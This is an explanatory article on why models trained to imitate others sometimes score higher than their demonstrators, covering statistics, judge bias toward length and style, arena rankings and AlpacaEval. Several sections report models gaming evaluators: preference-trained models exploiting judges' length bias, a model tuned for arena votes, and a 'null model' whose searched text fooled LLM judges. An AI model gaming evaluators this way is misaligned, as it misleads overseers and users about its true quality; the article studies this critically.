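# When an imitator scores higher than the model it was trained to imitate

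## Why a copy should not beat its original, and how it can

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from examples of someone else doing it. Developers collect the outputs of a demonstrator, such as a driver's steering, a clinician's diagnoses or another model's answers, and train an imitator to produce the same outputs in the same situations. The method has long been used in self-driving cars, helicopter control and robotics. It also applies to language models: *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that the standard rule for copying an expert is also the basis for training models that write text one piece at a time.

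*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes how an agent that only mimics an expert could outperform that expert as a common point of confusion, and explains that such agents are generally not designed to do so. Yet since 1970 researchers have repeatedly reported imitators that scored higher than their demonstrators, in psychological diagnosis, chess, image recognition and programming. Only some of these imitators were better at the task itself.

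### Training by imitation

The demonstrator receives a prompt x (a question, a chess position, a view of the road) and produces an output y. The imitator is a model that assigns a probability p(y|x) to every possible output for that prompt. Training adjusts the model until the outputs that the demonstrator actually produced become probable. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) defines as a sum over all the demonstrations:

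L = − Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The loss is zero if the imitator gives every demonstrated output a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall. An output with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. A language model writes in tokens, which are words and word fragments. The probability of a text, p(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of its tokens' losses.

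An imitator gets the lowest loss by copying the demonstrator's habits, including its mistakes. Suppose a demonstrator meets the same question many times and answers A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. An imitator that also gives A a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. An imitator that gives A a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because it incurs a large loss each time the demonstrator answers B. The loss depends only on how well the imitator predicts the demonstrator's answers, so these figures are the same whether A or B is correct.

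Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish imitation learning in this sense from distillation. An ordinary imitator learning from a driver at a crossroads receives only the driver's choice, such as "right". In distillation, a student model receives the teacher's full probabilities, say 80% right and 20% left, and is trained to match them. Developers of language models use "distillation" more loosely, for any training of one model on another's outputs or output probabilities.

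After training, an evaluator gives each output a score s(x, y). The evaluator may be an answer key, a suite of software tests, a human rater or a language model acting as judge. The imitator's training does not use these scores.

### The ceiling argument

A system's expected score on a prompt is the sum, over all the outputs it might produce, of each output's probability times its score:

expected score = Σ p(y|x) · s(x, y)

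An exact copy has the demonstrator's p(y|x) for every output. If the evaluator applies the same s to both, each term in the sum is the same, and so is the total. This holds even if the evaluator is unfair or incompetent. A judge that awarded points for long words, for example, would give the copy and the original the same average score. With several demonstrators, an exact copy reproduces their average behaviour, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transcendence* that this cannot outscore the best of them.

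This ceiling matters for AI safety because it would let people infer what a system cannot do from its training. A model that only copies people, the reasoning goes, cannot acquire abilities that people lack. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, the AI safety researcher Yudkowsky (2023) described this argument in order to reject it. If imitators can exceed their demonstrators, trust in a demonstrator does not automatically carry over to the copy.

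Practitioners often state the ceiling more strongly than the argument allows. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical book on training language models, Verma (2026) correctly writes, "Imitate them perfectly and you match them," but also concludes that an imitator can at best become as good as its demonstrator. This does not follow, because the argument covers only perfect copies, and an imperfect copy can score higher or lower than its original.

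The closer an imitator is to its demonstrator, the less their scores can differ. Closeness can be measured by the total variation distance, which *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) defines as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outputs. On a scale from 0 to 100, the expected scores of two systems at a distance of 0.05 can differ by at most 5 points, in either direction. But this limit depends on the distance over whole outputs, where small differences at each token can add up. If the imitator is within 0.01 of the demonstrator at every token, the distance over a 500-token answer can still reach 0.99, which allows a difference of up to 99 points. A model can therefore closely match its demonstrator at every token and still score noticeably better or worse on complete answers.

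### What a higher score can mean

When an imitator outscores its demonstrator, either the researchers scored the two under different conditions, the difference is due to chance, or the imitator is not an exact copy.

It is easy to overlook that an imitator and its original were tested under different conditions. A student may get five attempts at each question while its teacher gets one, or a model may be compared with a clinician who had two minutes per case. Text can also hide a difference in conditions. Yudkowsky imagines a list on the internet that gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the list could pick the primes and multiply them, which is easy, but a model that predicts the list from left to right has to factor the product, which can be extremely hard. A model that predicted such lists perfectly would be far better at factoring than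 the people who wrote them. This would not refute the ceiling argument, because those people knew the primes in advance and never had to factor the products.

Chance alone can put a copy noticeably ahead of its original. Suppose a demonstrator and an exact copy of it each have a 70% probability of answering any question correctly, and each is tested once on 500 questions. The standard error of the difference between their scores is about 2.9 percentage points, so the copy will lead by at least 3 points roughly 15% of the time. If researchers test twenty such copies against the demonstrator's single score and report only the best score, the chance of a lead that large rises to roughly 65%.

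Most of the interesting cases involve inexact copies. Developers can make a copy inexact after training by changing how they sample its answers. The sampling temperature is a setting that concentrates a model's choices on its most probable outputs when low and spreads them out when high. At a temperature of 1, the imitator in the example above answers A 70% of the time, like its demonstrator. Near 0, it answers A every time, which raises its accuracy on that question from 70% to 100% if A is correct but lowers it from 30% to 0% if B is correct.

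Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* how large this effect can be under favourable conditions. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who held many false beliefs about it, and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on the experts' writings. With 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts and each wrong in different ways, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' level, as the ceiling argument predicts. The conditions were favourable because the experimenters made the experts' errors independent, whereas real demonstrators tend to share misconceptions.

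One could instead classify the temperature under "different conditions". If the demonstrator is also a model, researchers can lower its temperature too and check whether the imitator still scores higher, but they can't do this with a human demonstrator.

Training can also make the copy inexact unintentionally. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared students with the teachers whose probabilities they had been trained to match. The students deviated from those probabilities systematically, often even on the training examples and even when both models had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity cannot be the reason. Such students can still classify more accurately than their teachers.

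### True quality and evaluator error

An inexact copy with a higher score may still be a worse system. Define the evaluator's error as the difference between the score it gives and the true quality of the work, such as the share of answers that are really correct. Then, for any two systems,

score gap = gap in true quality + gap in evaluator error

This holds by definition, but it shows that a researcher has to measure whether the evaluator overrates one system more than the other. If it overrates both equally, the errors cancel and the score gap is real. An evaluator that overrates the imitator more will exaggerate the imitator's advantage, and may even score it higher when it is actually worse.

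In an invented example, a demonstrator answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, while its imitator answers only 60 correctly but writes very confidently. A judge without an answer key accepts 90% of the correct answers from either. It also accepts 20% of the demonstrator's wrong answers, which tend to look hesitant, and 60% of the imitator's. The demonstrator therefore scores 63 + 6 = 69, and the imitator scores 54 + 24 = 78.

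| | Demonstrator | Imitator | Gap (imitator minus demonstrator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Evaluator error | −1 | +18 | +19 |
| Score | 69 | 78 | +9 |

The imitator is 10 points less accurate but scores 9 points higher. The calculation follows a formula for automatic judges used in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), in which the judged score equals the true accuracy times the share of correct answers the judge accepts, plus the error rate times the share of wrong answers it accepts.

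Real judges do treat models this unequally. Fiedler had the language model Mistral Large grade the answers of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from a benchmark with a known answer key. On an index where 0 means that a judge cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and 1 means that it always can, the judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 percentage points, but the judge's raw grades put the less accurate model ahead by 4.6 points. This shows that grading alone can produce a gap of a few points. Neither model imitated the other, so the result does not show how copying affects a judge.

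*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) splits the variation in benchmark scores into parts due to the questions, the randomness of the models' answers, the choice of judge, and a residual. Adding questions shrinks the random parts but does not reduce a judge's systematic leniency or strictness. In a test with five models and 80 conversational questions, one randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than all five judges together in 51% of repetitions. Even the full panel can be wrong, because averaging does not remove an error that all the judges share.

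### The candidate explanations

Two of the explanations researchers offer for a higher score rely mainly on evaluator error. In one, *evaluator exploitation*, the imitator's outputs earn more undeserved credit than the demonstrator's. Verma describes a training run in which the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. That run used reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score directly. Imitation training doesn't use the score, so an imitator can come to exploit the evaluator only through the demonstrations or because developers kept whichever version scored best.

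*Length and style* effects arise when the evaluator rewards the form of an answer regardless of its content. In the data behind *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 as judge favoured longer answers whatever their quality. Across the fifteen judges in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

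Under the other explanations, the imitator's true quality can be higher than the demonstrator's. *Denoising* removes the demonstrator's inconsistent errors, so the imitator gives the demonstrator's usual answer more reliably. *Regularization* is any training pressure that favours simpler or smoother functions over an exact fit to the data, which can keep the imitator from learning the demonstrator's quirks. *Latent capability* is skill the imitator already had from earlier training, which the demonstrations merely bring out. *Information beyond the demonstrations* is any other information that helps the imitator with the task. For example, someone may have discarded the demonstrator's failed attempts before training.

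## Chatbots that copied ChatGPT, judged by people

In early 2023, OpenAI sold access to its chatbots but kept the models and their training data private, so outsiders could see only the answers. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of language models that researchers could download and retrain. Several groups collected OpenAI's answers and fine-tuned LLaMA to reproduce them. Within months, some of these groups reported imitators that scored as well as or better than the original.

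### Alpaca's 90 wins to 89

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described an imitator that cost a Stanford team less than $600. It was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation. The team gave that model 175 human-written instructions with answers and had it generate 52,000 more. They then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on those 52,000 examples. The fine-tuning took three hours.

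Five students on the team compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and its teacher won 89.

This result shows no statistically significant difference between the two models. If each had an even chance in each of the 179 comparisons, Alpaca would win 89.5 on average, with a standard deviation of √(179 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.7 wins. Its total was half a win above that average, and it would have needed about 103 wins for a significant result by the usual test. The result also doesn't show that the models were equally good. A 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's true win rate runs from about 43% to 58%, so the teacher could have been clearly better even by these judges' standards.

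Taori and colleagues also noticed that Alpaca often hallucinated, meaning that it stated falsehoods fluently, and that it seemed to do so more than text-davinci-003. For instance, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which was the capital only until 1974. Alpaca imitated text-davinci-003's style more successfully, and both models typically gave shorter answers than ChatGPT.

### Two imitators that outscored ChatGPT

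*WizardLM* (2023) describes another imitator built on LLaMA 7B, this one trained to imitate ChatGPT. Its developers had ChatGPT rewrite Alpaca's instructions into harder ones and answer them, then trained the model on 70,000 of the results. Ten annotators ranked four models' unlabelled answers to 218 test instructions. Overall, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 40.8% of the time and WizardLM's 28.0%. But on the hardest instructions, they preferred WizardLM's 42.9% of the time and ChatGPT's 35.0%.

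That lead of 7.9 points is weak evidence. If each instruction counts once, the standard error of such a lead would be about 6 points on all 218 instructions, and larger on the hard ones alone. The developers also picked out this subgroup from a test that WizardLM lost overall. When GPT-4 graded the answers, it placed ChatGPT ahead on the hard instructions too. WizardLM's developers explained the disagreement partly by people's taste for "tidy and vivid formatting" and partly by the extra credit annotators gave to code that ran. The test did not separate credit for formatting, which could be evaluator error, from credit for working code, which is deserved.

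In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) reported a larger lead, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their 13B model beat gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to developers, on two sets of questions. Counting a tie as half a win, it won 57.5% of comparisons on MT-bench and 85.0% on Vicuna-bench. A win rate of 85.0% on Vicuna-bench's 80 questions is far too high to be due to chance.

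But OpenChat was trained partly on answers from GPT-4, a stronger model than the gpt-3.5-turbo it beat. Of its roughly 70,000 training conversations, about 6,000 came from GPT-4 and the rest from GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues marked each conversation with its source, gave GPT-4's conversations ten times the weight, and used the GPT-4 mark when they tested the model. The same base model trained in the ordinary way on the GPT-3.5 conversations alone won 16.9% of comparisons against gpt-3.5-turbo on MT-bench and 35.0% on Vicuna-bench. Trained on the GPT-4 conversations alone, it won 33.4% and 84.4%. Most of OpenChat's lead on Vicuna-bench therefore came from copying GPT-4. On MT-bench, even the full model led only when GPT-4 compared answers in pairs. When GPT-4 graded them one at a time, gpt-3.5-turbo scored higher.

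### The Berkeley experiment

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined whether such ratings reflected real ability. They trained three base models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B, to imitate ChatGPT, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of text. Most of the text was broad, everyday material that ChatGPT's users had posted online, including about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT.

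Gudibande and colleagues hired 71 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare answers to 255 prompts. For each prompt, three raters saw two unlabelled answers, one from ChatGPT and one from an imitator, and either chose the better one or called them equal. The majority vote decided each comparison. The researchers left out programming prompts because they did not expect these raters to review code reliably.

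Raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be equal to or better than ChatGPT's. That figure includes ties, so it isn't a win rate. If raters called 40% of the pairs equal, an exact copy of ChatGPT would also reach 70%, from the 40% of ties plus half of the remaining 60%. The imitator looked competitive with ChatGPT in these ratings, but they didn't show that it was better.

The researchers then gave the imitators three objectively scored tests: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (questions about facts found on Wikipedia) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). Adding broad imitation data left accuracy flat or lowered it on every test, while using a larger base model raised it steadily. The human ratings also levelled off quickly as the amount of imitation data grew.

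Imitating ChatGPT on a narrower task worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had it write 6,000 more like them. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions that each model then answered correctly. ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
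| 6,000 pairs in the style of the test | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow data closed 5 of the 14 points between the smaller model and ChatGPT, and 7 of the 11 points for the larger one. The 6,000 training pairs are unlikely to have contained the answers to most of the test questions. More probably, they taught the model to retrieve facts it already held and to state them in the expected form. Form matters because the test accepts only answers that exactly match the key, and the answers in the training pairs were just a few words long. Exact matching may also have penalized the broad imitators, which had learned to answer at length. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that a mismatch between conversational training and the tests had caused the declines. The fall from 17 to 10 may therefore overstate how much knowledge the model lost.

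The imitators' accuracy stayed flat, but their style moved steadily closer to ChatGPT's. The next table compares LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's to the same prompts, before imitation training and after three amounts of it. The last column compares a second answer from ChatGPT with its first, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| | No imitation | 20M tokens | 80M | 150M | ChatGPT again |
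|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

After 150 million tokens, the imitator used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT itself. It had reached ChatGPT's authoritative tone by 20 million.

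Copying style can explain why an imitator ties with its teacher. If raters judge mainly by style and the two styles match, each model should win about half the time, even if the imitator makes more factual errors. In the earlier equation, the imitator's gap in true quality is negative, and a positive gap in evaluator error cancels it. To win clearly, an imitator needs another advantage, such as a better teacher, as in OpenChat's case, or a style that raters prefer to the original's.

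### Why style is easier to copy than facts

When a model is trained on 50,000 ChatGPT conversations, almost every one shows ChatGPT's tone and layout, but a particular fact, such as a historical date, may appear only once. LLaMA had already been trained on a great deal of well-organized prose, so it only needed to learn when to write that way.

In later experiments, researchers observed the two kinds of learning separately. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a small Chinese model, on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it did not. The model learned the question-and-answer format in its first one or two passes through the data. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers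 left out the unknown facts. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) had also found that models learned examples with new facts more slowly, and hallucinated more as they learned them. The Berkeley team made only one pass through its data, which may have been enough to learn style but not facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also trained Qwen on 15,000 examples from Alpaca's own dataset. A language model used as a judge chose Qwen's answers over a fixed set of reference answers in 38.8% of cases before training and 50.5% after four passes through the data. Over the same training, Qwen's accuracy on facts outside the training set fell from 82.0% to 79.5%. In another run, the researchers updated only the model's attention layers, which had almost completely prevented it from learning new facts in the first experiment. This run still produced about 70% of the gain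 in preference. Most of the gain therefore probably did not depend on new factual knowledge, although some of it may reflect a real improvement in following instructions.

A copied answer may assert things that the imitator has no way of knowing, and training on it then teaches the imitator to sound sure while guessing. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested a remedy on 3,468 human-written demonstrations by removing any claim that the base model could not consistently recall. When the retrained model wrote short biographies, evidence supported 56.2% of its claims, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it refused to write about 252 of the 500 people in the test, up from 4, and made only about half as many supported claims in total. A rater who values full, confident answers might well prefer the less accurate model.

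Raters can see length, layout and tone at a glance, but they have to look up facts. In one of the Berkeley examples, a user asks how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitator both open with an overview, list the differences and close with a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct and the imitator's is entirely wrong, but only a reader who knows the algorithms would notice. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) likewise tended to treat dense answers with many references as good, whether or not the references were credible.

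*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users favoured answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. In their model of the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had almost the same, 0.273. These are correlations, so another feature of heavily cited answers could be responsible.

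### What the Berkeley result leaves open

The largest base model in the Berkeley experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the training data consisted mostly of conversations that happened to be available in 2023. Gudibande and colleagues noted that choosing the data differently, or using ChatGPT's feedback as well as its answers, might work better. They also noted that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions during training, which would exaggerate its advantage. Their results for larger base models suggest that imitation is more useful when the imitator starts with more knowledge.

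Developers have since had more success training students on long, step-by-step solutions from reasoning models, which has often raised measured ability substantially, according to *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025). The Berkeley result therefore doesn't show that imitation can transfer only style. Style and substance are also harder to separate in reasoning. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) cites research by Lippmann and Yang that found much of the gain in small distilled models came from copying the style of the teacher's reasoning. If a model solves more problems because it has copied the habit of working in steps, its true quality has improved.

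### How much style sways votes today

The largest collections of human ratings now come from public "arenas", where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Chatbot Arena, the best known, ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts votes from the difference in strength. In August 2024, the group that ran the site added style to the formula, as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains:

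P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_f · z_f)

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns any number into a probability. Each z_f is the relative difference between the two answers in one feature (length, headers, lists or bold text). The coefficient γ_f measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Once these features are accounted for, β measures the model's strength.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each of the others. If two models were equally strong, an answer that was one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of votes. An answer that also led by one standard deviation in each of lists, headers and bold text would win about 58%. Differences in style could therefore produce a lead as large as several reported in 2023. After the adjustment, the small model Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th, and Claude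 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and emotional tone to the features that the arena's rankings correct for. Very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that lost rank after the correction. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". A developer who tunes a model in this way can gain votes without making its answers more accurate. Other leaderboards have adopted similar corrections, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes one that also adjusts for loading time.

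*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found that style was still associated with winning. It analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. With other features of presentation held constant, an answer one standard deviation ahead in bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. The increase was 8% for length and 17% for variety of vocabulary. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, while the company's more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43.

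But an adjusted ranking is not necessarily a better measure of ability, since a capable model may write longer and better-organized answers because it has more to say. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The index had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with the ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with the fully adjusted ranking. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. They write that researchers would need to vary an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed to find out how much of the association between presentation and ranking is bias.

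## Automatic judges, answer length and students of the judge

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so since 2023 developers have often used a language model to choose between answers instead. In the early years the judge was usually a version of GPT-4, which many developers also wanted to copy. On a benchmark judged by GPT-4, a model trained to imitate GPT-4 can score higher than GPT-4 itself.

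### How AlpacaEval works

In May 2023, several of Alpaca's developers released AlpacaEval, a benchmark with 805 fixed instructions, most of them simple requests. For each instruction, it stores an answer from a reference model. A new model answers the same instructions, and the judge sees each pair of answers in random order and picks the better one. The win rate is the percentage of instructions on which the judge picks the new model's answer. A pair of identical answers counts as half a win, so the reference model scores 50% against itself.

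The first version of AlpacaEval used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo, a later and cheaper model, in both roles. It also counts the probability the judge gives each answer instead of only its choice, so a 70% preference for an answer adds 0.7 of a win. According to the documentation, 1,000 comparisons cost $300 and took about ten hours of work with human judges, compared with $13.60 and 24 minutes with GPT-4.

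The developers checked the judge against paid crowd-workers, with four workers judging each of about 650 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with the majority 69.2% of the time, slightly more often than a single worker agreed with the majority of the other three (65.7%). But always picking the longer answer would have matched the majority 62.2% of the time, so agreeing with these workers does not require much understanding. When the two answers clearly differed in length, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time and people chose it 64% of the time. The developers also observed that both GPT-4 and the workers tended to put style ahead of factual accuracy.

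### A student ranked above GPT-4

In September 2023, Xwin-LM's 70-billion-parameter model took first place on AlpacaEval. According to its model card, *Xwin LM 70B V0.1*, it was the first model to surpass GPT-4 on the benchmark. It beat text-davinci-003 on 95.57% of the instructions, compared with 95.28% for GPT-4.

This lead amounts to about two instructions out of 805. Each win rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the ranking could easily be due to chance. The direct comparison is much stronger evidence of a real preference, because GPT-4 as judge chose Xwin-LM's answer over its own in 60.61% of cases, about six standard errors above 50%.

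The two results do not fit on a single scale of strength. Under the Bradley–Terry model that the arenas use, the scores against text-davinci-003 imply that Xwin-LM should beat GPT-4 about 52% of the time. A later version with 13 billion parameters fits even worse. The Xwin-LM project reports a score of 93.22% for it against text-davinci-003, which is below GPT-4's score and implies that it should beat GPT-4 roughly 40% of the time, but it actually did so 70.36% of the time. A likely reason is that text-davinci-003's answers are weak enough for most competent answers to beat them. When both answers are competent, the judge has less to distinguish them by, and length and detail can decide which one it prefers.

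*Xwin-LM* (Ni, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later described how the developers train such models, starting from Meta's Llama 2. They first fine-tune it on 6,206 conversations in which GPT-4 wrote the answers. GPT-4 then compares about 240,000 pairs of the student's own answers, and the developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer GPT-4 would prefer. Next, the student writes 64 answers to each of many prompts and trains on the one the reward model scores highest. The last step is direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The final evaluation also uses GPT-4.

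Only the first training step is imitation. The later steps train the student to produce answers that GPT-4 prefers, and GPT-4's preferences also determine the benchmark score. In the 7B model, these later steps raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7.41 points when the model gave one answer per instruction, but by only 1.05 points when the reward model picked the best of 64 answers. Ni and colleagues conclude that the later steps mainly make the student produce its good answers more reliably. A good answer here is one that scores highly on a model of GPT-4's preferences.

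Two sample questions on the model card show why the lead is hard to interpret. In one, someone puts a plate on top of an apple and carries the plate from the kitchen to another room. Xwin-LM gives the better answer, correctly saying that the apple stayed in the kitchen, while GPT-4 says that it moved too. The other question asks for the French for "good evening". GPT-4 answers in one sentence, and Xwin-LM's answer is mainly longer, giving the same translation and adding when to use it, what its parts mean and how to pronounce it. In a copy of the leaderboard in *Reflection-Tuning* (2023), the 7B version of Xwin-LM averaged 1,894 characters per answer and GPT-4 averaged 1,365.

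The model card also lists scores on four tests with answer keys, but none for GPT-4. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) compares Xwin-LM with Tülu 2, another open model with 70 billion parameters. Xwin-LM led by 95.8% to 86.6% on AlpacaEval, which uses an automatic judge, but trailed on two tests with definite answers, by 65.5% to 73.0% on grade-school mathematics and by 65.0% to 67.3% on the MMLU exam questions.

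### Correcting for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference model's. They modelled the probability that the judge prefers model m to the reference model b on instruction x:

P(m beats b) = σ( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x )

Here σ is the same function as in the arena's formula, and the three terms stand for the models, the length of the answers and the instruction:

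- θ is a model's general strength.
- d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The function tanh levels off, so an extremely long answer earns little more than a long one.
- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ measures how much a model's results depend on it.

The researchers first estimate the difficulty of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so that a new entry does not change old scores. Finally, they set d to zero, calculate the probability for each of the 805 instructions and average the results to get the length-controlled win rate.

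An invented example shows how length can reverse a result. Suppose a student would win 40% of comparisons with its teacher at equal length, or −0.41 inside the σ. If its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 1, the length term adds 0.76 and the student wins 59%. Setting the length term to zero returns the win rate to 40%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models to answer either as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

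| Win rate | Model | Concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| Raw | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| Raw | Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Length-controlled | GPT-4 Turbo | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Length-controlled | GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Length-controlled | Claude 2.1 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Changing one sentence in the prompt shifted GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by as much as 41 points. Length control reduced this effect to about 10 points, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points by writing in more detail, enough to match GPT-4's normal answers. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but the correction cannot separate useful detail from padding.

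Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The arena is an imperfect standard, because its voters also favour longer answers.

Correcting for length changed several comparisons between GPT-4 and open models. In March 2024, one open model based on Mistral had a raw win rate of 34.9%, ahead of GPT-4's 23.6%. Its answers averaged 2,616 characters, almost twice as many as GPT-4's, and each was the best of 16 attempts. After the correction, GPT-4 led by 38.1% to 30.0%. Models trained on preferences dropped the most places in the ranking. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

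### Training against the judge

Small models soon scored above GPT-4 even with length control. A leaderboard from May 2024, reproduced in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), lists the 7B model Storm-7B at 51.8%, above GPT-4 Turbo's 50.0%. That entry used a search over several candidate texts, and Storm-7B scored 48.9% without it. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports 50.5% for a 7B model whose training penalized long answers. That training also lowered the model's score on mathematics problems.

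By January 2025, *AlphaPO* (2025) had reached 53.0% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval with a model based on Llama 3 8B. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 harder questions, that model won only 36.0% of comparisons, even though its opponent was an older GPT-4 that clearly loses to GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval. The small model had matched GPT-4 Turbo only in one judge's comparisons on mostly simple requests, which is a much narrower achievement than matching its ability.

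*Camels in a Changing Climate* reports scores for the same 70B Tülu 2 model before and after DPO, which isolates the effect of preference training. The model's AlpacaEval win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Its MMLU score barely changed (67.3% to 67.8%), its mathematics score slipped from 73.0% to 71.5%, and its score on questions in several languages fell from 53.6 to 35.8. The win rate with the judge therefore rose without a general rise in accuracy, though the answers may well have become more helpful in ways that the accuracy tests miss.

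Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested an extreme case of optimization against the judge in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*. Their "null model" ignores the question and always returns the same text. Texts that only asked for a good grade won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then designed a text to mislead the judge and refined it by automated search, without using the benchmarks' own questions. The table compares this text's results with those of the best genuine models whose scores the benchmarks' operators had verified by October 2024.

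| | Null model | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

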